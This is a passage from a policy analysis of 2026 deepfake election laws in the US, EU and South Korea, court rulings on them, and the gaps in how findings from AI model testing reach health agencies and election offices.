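Minnesota's law is tougher than California's because it makes sharing a deepfake a crime. It defines a deepfake as material so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it shows something the person depicted really said or did. Christopher Kohls, who made a parody video advert with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the law with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reshared the advert.

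On 9 February 2026, a federal appeals court declined to suspend the law, without deciding whether it is constitutional, in an opinion by Chief Judge Colloton (2026). The court found that Kohls had no standing because he hadn't shown that the law harmed him. Franson had standing because she had shared the video without its parody label and a reasonable person might have believed it. But she had sued more than a year after the law took effect, and the court said that such a delay can justify refusing an emergency order (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, 2026). The plaintiffs asked for a rehearing in March.

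Franson's case shows a practical problem with labels. The maker of a parody can label it, but the label may disappear when somebody else shares a copy. The person who shared it could then be prosecuted, even though the maker did nothing wrong.

X has brought its own challenge to Minnesota's deepfake law. In December 2025, a judge ruled that the company couldn't pursue its Section 230 claim because it hadn't shown that it ever spreads deepfakes with the intent to influence an election (MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*). Minnesota has since asked the court to dismiss X's revised case, arguing that the company still faces no credible threat of prosecution (Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*). If the state is right, X's challenge is less likely to succeed, but the law also does little to make platforms act. It mainly threatens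 individuals, who are harder to find and less able to stop a video from spreading.

### Labels in Montana and Europe

Requiring a label restricts speech less than a ban, but the requirement can still fail in court. Montana's law covers AI-generated adverts that depict a candidate or party with intent to injure their reputation or otherwise deceive voters. According to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), a judge ruled that the law is likely unconstitutional, even though it allows campaigns to run such adverts in the 60 days before an election if they carry a set disclaimer.

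The political committee Accountability in State Government had sent flyers with photographs of candidates altered to add details such as pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained, and a state commissioner opened an investigation. He later said he would dismiss the complaints, but the judge let the case continue. On 16 September 2026, she found that the law discriminated by viewpoint and was broader than necessary, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. She barred enforcement only against the committee and its treasurer, so everyone else in Montana still had to use the disclaimer in the midterms. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports the ruling as a win for the committee's adverts in that election.

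Montana could reduce the viewpoint problem by requiring the same label on flattering and hostile adverts, but the label might not achieve much. Kuckuk (2025), of the National Conference of State Legislatures, told Vermont legislators that the research is unclear on whether labels work. The effects are small, the wording matters, and a label may hurt the campaign that uses it. An honest campaign could therefore lose support by labelling a harmless advert, while a dishonest one could avoid that loss by leaving the label off. Most of the AI-made adverts that researchers found before the midterms had no disclaimer, although the law did not require one on all of them.

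The EU's labelling duties are broader. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies to make clear when people are dealing with a chatbot (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose them, though obvious satire needs only a discreet notice. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a disclosure, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

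Companies that make AI generators must also mark the output so that software can recognise it. Tech Jack Solutions reports that an amendment delayed this duty until 2 December 2026, but only for systems already in use before August. That date has passed, so all of these duties now apply. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, notes that publishers don't have to label material they released before the rules began.

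Article 50 will probably work best on companies and political parties with offices in Europe and a reputation to protect. It doesn't require disclosure from people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and a covert operation abroad has no reason to obey it. Hidden marks could still help if such an operation used a mainstream generator.

### Platforms and political adverts in Europe

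The EU has no equivalent of Section 230's broad immunity. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. Platforms must have a reasonable system for handling political deepfakes, which could include labels, faster review before an election or changes to recommendations, but the act doesn't require them to delete every one.

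This approach doesn't require a government official to judge each video, but it is slow. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in December 2024 over its handling of election risks, less than two weeks after Romania's court annulled the vote. A year later, it fined X €120 million for other breaches, including a poor public archive of adverts, which researchers need to study advertising in elections.

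The EU's political advertising rules have applied in full since 10 October 2025. Each political advert must carry a label that identifies its sponsor and shows where to find information about its cost and the election concerned. Platforms may use personal data to target political adverts only with the person's explicit consent. Sponsors from outside the EU generally can't buy political adverts in the three months before a vote. The rules apply whether or not an advert contains AI, and they could cover paid influencers like those in Romania.

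Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. This stopped foreign buyers from placing political ads on those services, but it also deprived small parties of a cheap way to reach voters. Campaigns can still post without paying, and unpaid posts carry none of the required information. Limits on targeting are also unlikely to reduce AI persuasion much, because personalisation makes AI only slightly more persuasive.

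### South Korea's 90-day ban

South Korea amended its election law in December 2023 to ban realistic AI-generated video, audio and images in campaigning during the 90 days before a vote. Violators face up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won. Before that period, campaigns may use such material if they label it.

The National Election Commission found 388 violations of the deepfake ban around the parliamentary election of April 2024 and more than 10,000 around the presidential election of June 2025. The increase could reflect more deepfakes, a more thorough search or both. The commission mostly asked for the posts to be removed. The ban evidently didn't stop people from making deepfakes, but it gave officials a legal basis for removing them quickly. Neither count shows how many voters saw the posts before they were removed.

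The ban is easy to apply because officials don't have to prove that a video deceived anyone, but for the same reason it covers a lot of harmless material. In 2022, Yoon Suk-yeol's winning presidential campaign openly used an AI version of him to answer voters' questions. A candidate who did that now would have to stop three months before the vote.

### Narrow laws or broad ones?

A law against false voting information needn't mention AI, and it avoids most of the problems that defeated California's legislation. Officials can check a claim about when polls close against a public record, and nobody needs to lie about that to make a political point. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the US Supreme Court wrote that it didn't doubt a state's power to prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures.

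Two cases show how hard it can be to convict people accused of deceiving voters. Douglass Mackey posted images in 2016 that told Hillary Clinton's supporters they could vote by text message, and texts came from at least 4,900 phone numbers. A jury convicted him of conspiracy, but an appeals court overturned the verdict in July 2025 because prosecutors hadn't proved that he joined an agreement with others. Steve Kramer, who arranged the fake Biden robocall, argued that the New Hampshire primary wasn't a real election because the national party hadn't approved it. A jury acquitted him in June 2025, although the FCC had already fined him $6 million over the calls. A law against any individual knowingly spreading false voting instructions would not have required prosecutors to prove that Mackey joined an agreement.

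The case for broader bans is that some of the worst fakes have nothing to do with voting procedure. A law that covers only polling places and deadlines would not ban the video that accused James Talarico of sexual misconduct. Defamation law might help him, but a lawsuit takes far longer than a campaign. The fake withdrawal of Catherine Connolly is more borderline. A legislature could reasonably treat the list of candidates as voting information, because voters can check it just as they can check a polling place or a deadline.

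But a broad American ban would have done little about the Talarico video either. Researchers traced it to a Russian operation that no state prosecutor can reach. The ban would mainly affect domestic campaigns, satirists and ordinary users, whose speech the Constitution protects most strongly. With no clear evidence that deepfakes have changed the result of an American election, the United States is better off with narrow laws.

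Politicians can abuse either kind of law. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, singled out Kohls's parody of Harris, a fellow Democrat, as illegal under one of the new laws, according to *Kohls v. Ellison*, published by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. In Montana, the candidates complained about a critic. An investigation can silence someone during a campaign even if the state drops it later.

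Narrow laws carry a smaller version of this risk. An official who runs a badly organised election could call a true report of closed polling places false. Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms* describes how Maryland's new law has its elections administrator act on credible reports of election misinformation, which gives one office considerable influence over the response. Requiring proof that the speaker knew the claim was false would protect people who make honest mistakes. A quick hearing before a judge would also help, because a ruling after election day comes too late for a silenced speaker to reach voters.

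### Annulling a vote

Cancelling an election is the most drastic remedy, because a court overrules what the voters decided. After Romania's constitutional court cancelled an election in 2024, the Council of Europe asked the Venice Commission, its advisory body on constitutional law, when cancellation is justified. The Commission's answer, the *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025), doesn't assess the Romanian decision itself.

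The commission requires clearly established facts that prove significant violations, and the violations must be serious enough that they may have changed the outcome. It considers proof of an actual change too strict a requirement, but there must be "genuine and objective doubts" about the result. National tests vary. Norway and Romania require that an effect on the result be more likely than not, while Germany requires a concrete possibility of an effect that isn't entirely remote. Austria requires only a violation that could have influenced the result, and in 2016 its court annulled a presidential run-off without evidence of intentional fraud.

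The example of a fake recording about eight closed polling places shows how a court might apply these conditions. The estimated loss there was 480 votes. If the losing candidate was 200 votes behind, at least 341 of the missing voters would have had to support that candidate to reverse the result, because:

341 − 139 = 202

That is 71% of them, which is plausible only if the eight areas strongly favour the loser. The commission recommends limiting a rerun to the affected areas where possible, so a court could order a rerun in those areas.

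A fake scandal is much harder to handle, since nobody can count the votes it changed. The commission doubts that the content of a candidate's campaign messages could justify annulling an election, because freedom of expression protects most of it. It sees stronger grounds in violations of the rules on campaign money and transparency, including the rules on support from other people or from abroad. A court would therefore have more reason to act on undeclared payments for a deepfake than on the false claim in it.

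A low standard of proof would also be dangerous. If courts treated views of a fake as votes it had changed, a foreign government could get an election cancelled by spreading a fake and letting investigators find it. To guard against weak evidence, the commission insists that a court explain its reasoning and not rely solely on classified intelligence, which the public can't check.

Under a separate rule, Norway's parliament can order a new election by a two-thirds majority if an extraordinary event, which may include a cyberattack or disinformation campaign, kept a significant part of the electorate from voting. The two-thirds requirement makes it harder for a governing party to use the rule alone, but it may also let the losing side block a rerun that the country needs.

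A rerun doesn't restore the original contest. The commission advises fixing the problem that caused the annulment before the rerun. It found in 2009 that most member states let a candidate who had broken the rules stand again. Romania barred Călin Georgescu from its repeat election in May 2025. OSCE/ODIHR (2025) observed that election and criticised eligibility requirements based on court rulings instead of clear legal provisions. It also found that the authorities' oversight of online campaigning was fragmented and that inauthentic online behaviour by candidates was still widespread.

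## How does a warning reach the bodies that must act on it?

AI developers and government testers usually learn of a dangerous new ability first, but health agencies and election offices have to prepare for it. None of the American laws and orders described here requires anyone to pass such findings on to those agencies and offices. The federal programme for examining models before release covers only hacking ability, and state laws make developers report certain incidents but not worrying test results. Election offices used to get warnings about foreign deception through a federal network, which the Trump administration cut back heavily before the 2026 midterms.

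### Who does each step

Bernardi and colleagues describe a three-step adaptation cycle in which society identifies and assesses a risk, chooses and carries out a response, and evaluates how well the response worked. They define resilience as the capacity to adapt in this way. Some adaptation happens without a plan, but they argue that deliberate effort usually improves it.

With AI, the steps fall to organisations that have little contact with one another. A developer can find out during testing that a new model gives much better laboratory advice, but the health agencies that can stockpile respirators and monitor a city's sewage seldom test AI models. Evaluation is the step most likely to be no one's responsibility, because an agency that never received a warning has no reason to ask why it didn't come.

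Somebody also has to turn the warning into advice that officials can use. A county health department can do very little with the news that a model has reached a company's High threshold for biology. State officials could use a judgement that broader disease monitoring has become more urgent, with an estimate of how many months they have to set it up.

### From a model test to a health agency

Suppose a company tests an unreleased model and finds that it could give novices substantial help with a known pathogen. Under the company's safety framework, this finding triggers stronger safeguards. The company will probably publish part of the finding in a system card when it releases the model. Health agency staff can read the card then, but they will have missed the chance to act in the weeks before release, and the card leaves out the most sensitive details.

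Government testers might learn of a danger earlier. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* mentions voluntary testing arrangements between the US Commerce Department and several leading developers. The department's testing centre, CAISI, runs them. In Britain, AISI does similar work inside the science ministry. In late 2024, AISI and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, including their biological abilities. AISI isn't a regulator, so it depends on companies' cooperation and can't delay a release. But it is part of the same government as the UK Health Security Agency, which should make a warning easier to pass on.

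The table follows the finding through the American system.

| Hand-over | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to federal testers | Voluntary agreements | A duty to share results before release |
| Testers to the federal health department | Officials can choose to share findings | A duty, a deadline and a named recipient |
| Health department to states and hospitals | An alert network built for outbreaks | A rule on when an AI finding justifies an alert |

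The rules for reporting disease are much firmer. State laws require American doctors and laboratories to report certain infections. Under the International Health Regulations, a government that judges an event to be a possible international emergency has 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization. These duties start only once somebody is ill, so they don't help institutions use the adaptation buffer.

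### The federal testing order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which AI models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". The government and the developers choose these partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

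In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) explains why an administration that had opposed AI regulation changed course. Anthropic had revealed that its Claude Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws, and experts expected other companies, including Chinese ones, to match it soon. The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models.

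This history helps explain why the order is so narrow. The classified tests measure only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was much better at virology but no better at hacking wouldn't qualify. The order gives roles to the Treasury and to the defence, homeland security and commerce departments. It doesn't name the health department or the Election Assistance Commission, though other agencies can take part "as appropriate". The testers may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers, but state and local authorities have no right to see them. These authorities can get help obtaining cybersecurity tools, which an election office could use to protect its computers.

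The order rules out mandatory licensing, and WilmerHale concludes that developers keep control over when they release a model. But Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that, in practice, the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products, without oversight from Congress.

Outsiders can't easily settle this disagreement, because the rules are secret. The administration finalised its voluntary framework at the start of August but still hadn't published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* (2026). Protect Democracy, the advocacy group that published Allen's article, sued for documents about the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration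 then declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the group. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government's list of withheld material covers 30 records totalling 60 pages, including the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Protect Democracy had also asked for the names of the trusted partners and the legal basis for the programme.

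The government has good reasons to keep the tests secret. If it published them, developers could train their models to pass, and attackers might learn which weaknesses to look for. These reasons apply much less to the rules about who receives a warning and how soon. A health official who can't read the framework can't tell whether a finding about biology would reach them.

Secrecy can also favour large companies. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that the government largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the rules, and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants the framework published. Allen also describes the framework as applying only to certain models whose developers keep the code private, which would exclude open-weight releases.

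At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House has since given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor could catch a company that ignores its own test results, but someone would still have to report those results to the agencies that need to act on them.

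### State laws on frontier developers

Three states have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the New York dates below, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the dates for the Illinois audits.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
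|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger; protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

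The differences between the deadlines would matter in a fast outbreak. In the previous invented example, 100 infections doubled every four days, so there would be about 170 after 72 hours and about 1,350 after 15 days. California's 24-hour rule would probably apply there if the developer knew that its model was involved.

None of these deadlines helps much with an early warning. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers events that have already harmed someone, such as a death resulting from the theft of a model's weights. A test showing that a model could help a novice doesn't qualify. The closest the law comes to an early warning is a separate requirement that large developers summarize their catastrophic risk assessments for the state, normally every three months. But those summaries concern models that the developers use internally.

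California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which may forward them to the federal government or other state agencies but doesn't have to. New York has put its new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which has no particular connection to hospitals or laboratories. Both states could solve much of the problem with a standing instruction to forward biological reports to the state health department the same day.

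Election deception falls outside California's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A fake recording that kept several hundred people from voting could decide a local race without coming close to either threshold.

### The proposals in Congress

Hashim and colleagues compare the three serious bills on advanced AI that members of Congress have proposed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

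| Proposal | Who evaluates the models | Rules on release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | The government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block a release |

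Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, and it would let CAISI limit how quickly a company's models gain new capabilities. It is the only proposal with formal bipartisan support, though it has just one Republican backer. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Eighteen months is about six times the latest measured lag between hosted and open-weight models, so a dangerous ability could appear and spread widely in the meantime.

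Any of these bills would improve the first hand-over, because a regulator with legal powers wouldn't have to rely on companies to volunteer their results. But a regulator in the Commerce Department would be no better connected to hospitals and polling places than CAISI is now. Congress could close that gap for biological findings at little expense by naming a health department official who must receive them and setting a deadline.

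### Monitoring AI in biological research

In July 2026, the administration published a policy that ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. Under provisions quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy will convene a group of agencies to monitor advances where AI and biology meet, including research done entirely on computers.

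The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists use it to design new biological agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern". It applies once a funding proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent in a way that meets the definition of dangerous research. The main control therefore comes when somebody wants to turn a design into physical material, as in the rules on DNA screening (NSTM-6). This spares the many researchers who model pathogens to develop vaccines from review, but a federally funded team could also produce a hazardous, easily copied design without this kind of review.

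The new group is the best existing candidate to carry a warning from AI testers to health agencies, since its job is to follow both fields. But its instruction to monitor doesn't give it test results from companies and CAISI, or a duty to alert someone when those results are worrying, and it would need both.

### Election warnings before the midterms

An election office is most likely to need a warning about a particular operation, such as a foreign group preparing a fake recording of the county's election director. Until 2025, several federal bodies could help pass on such warnings. The FBI had a task force on foreign influence, and the State Department and the intelligence agencies had their own centres. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) worked directly with election offices and funded a network that the offices used to share warnings.

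The administration closed or shrank all of these, arguing mainly that the work went beyond the agencies' proper role and threatened free speech, or that it duplicated other work. Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote that disbanding the FBI task force would free resources for more pressing priorities and end the risk of "further weaponization". Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused his department's office of helping to censor Americans. CISA cited duplication when it cut funding for information-sharing networks.

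The free-speech complaint has some basis, because federal officials had passed on reports about Americans' posts to social media companies, which then decided whether to remove the posts. The Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to such contacts in 2024 without deciding whether they were lawful. But the complaint is a poor reason to stop warning a county that a foreign group is impersonating its staff, because that warning doesn't require anyone to remove a post.

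CNN reported two days before the election that federal channels for warning election officials were at their weakest since 2016 (quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats*, 2026). Intelligence officials were still tracking efforts by Russia, China and Iran, according to the nearly one dozen experts CNN interviewed, but cuts had made it hard to pass what they learned to the people responsible for acting on it. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) had warned in July that the work of detecting such efforts was suffering too.

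In *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, DiMolfetta (2026) cites sources who said cooperation between the federal government and industry had also weakened, just as AI was making deceptive messages cheaper to produce and spread.

CISA published a security plan for election infrastructure only 40 days before the midterms. Officials called it too late, according to ABC News' *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan comes* (2026). By then, many offices would have had little time to train staff or buy equipment.

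Trust had also broken down. In an August call described in *‘I don’t trust you’* (Nissenbaum, 2026), Democratic state officials criticised Homeland Security leaders for weak support. Mannix (2026), in *Election Officials Fear Trump Has Compromised Cybersecurity Agency*, reports that critics think the administration had undermined CISA. An official who distrusts the sender may ignore a true warning or waste hours checking it.

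Some states have begun building their own networks. Johnson (2026), in *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates*, reports that these states also took legal precautions after firings at the Election Assistance Commission and a Justice Department warning about voter rolls. Officials feared a criminal investigation if they refused to follow federal directives they didn't trust. The midterm results showed no visible effect of foreign interference, so nobody knows how much harm the weaker channels did.

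### Exercises and steady funding

A rehearsal can reveal where a warning would not get passed on in a real incident. The Brennan Center describes an exercise in Arizona in which election officials and others faced realistic AI-related incidents. One participant found that "the chaos was disorienting at first" but became easier to handle. The exercise also reassured people, because many of the defences they needed were ordinary, such as regular checks for impersonation and a plan for communicating quickly.

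To test whether a warning would arrive, an exercise needs to start before the fake recording is in circulation. It could begin with an invented finding at an AI company or intelligence agency, then record when each office received the warning and what the office did next. Health agencies could run the same drill with an invented test result about biology.

Exercises achieve little if nobody fixes the problems they expose. In 2019, the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, a simulated influenza pandemic that involved 12 states. It revealed confusion over which federal agency was in charge and shortages of money and equipment. When COVID-19 arrived a few months later, the country had evaluated the exercise but hadn't begun the next cycle of preparation, and many of the same problems appeared.

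Fixing problems takes steady funding. Congress gave states $380 million for election security in 2018 and $425 million for 2020, but only $15 million in 2025. The Brennan Center wants reliable funding on the scale of the years just after 2016, with states replacing some of the lost federal help. One-off grants are enough to buy equipment, but a county can't responsibly hire a security specialist if the money for the salary may run out after the next election.

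### The case against central coordination

A single federal channel is efficient when it works. Its main weakness is that one administration's decisions can weaken the warnings available to every state at once, as happened in the 2026 midterms. A president could also misuse the channel. News From The States' *Dems in Congress say they’re wary Trump won't accept results of election* (2026) reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees prepared in case Trump alleged foreign interference to discredit unfavourable results, and wanted intelligence leaders to be immediately reachable if he did.

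The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, thinks voters should stay sceptical of what they see online instead of relying on the government to protect them. It credits this scepticism with making deepfakes less harmful in 2024. Scepticism helps people reject obvious fakes, but listeners already reject many real recordings, and a county would not find out from voters' scepticism that a foreign group had copied its director's voice.

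States can't entirely replace the federal government as a source of warnings, because they have no foreign intelligence services. They can monitor their own sewage for disease but can't easily detect an outbreak abroad. The practical question is how many routes a warning should have.

An invented example shows the value of a second route. Suppose that a warning has to pass from a developer to federal testers, then to another federal agency, a state and finally a county. If each of these four hand-overs works 80% of the time, the chance that the warning arrives is:

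0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

With a second, independent route that is equally reliable, the chance that at least one copy arrives is:

1 − (1 − 0.41)² ≈ 65%

A legal duty that made each hand-over 95% reliable would raise the chance further, to 81%, with only one route. Real routes are rarely independent, since the same funding cut or political dispute can block several. A network that states fund and run would fail for different reasons than a federal one, so it would be a more useful backup than a second federal office.

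The federal government should therefore be required to tell states and counties what it learns, while they decide how to respond and keep their own channels for hearing from companies and one another. If this duty covered only facts about threats and included no power to request the removal of posts, it would also answer much of the administration's objection to the old system.
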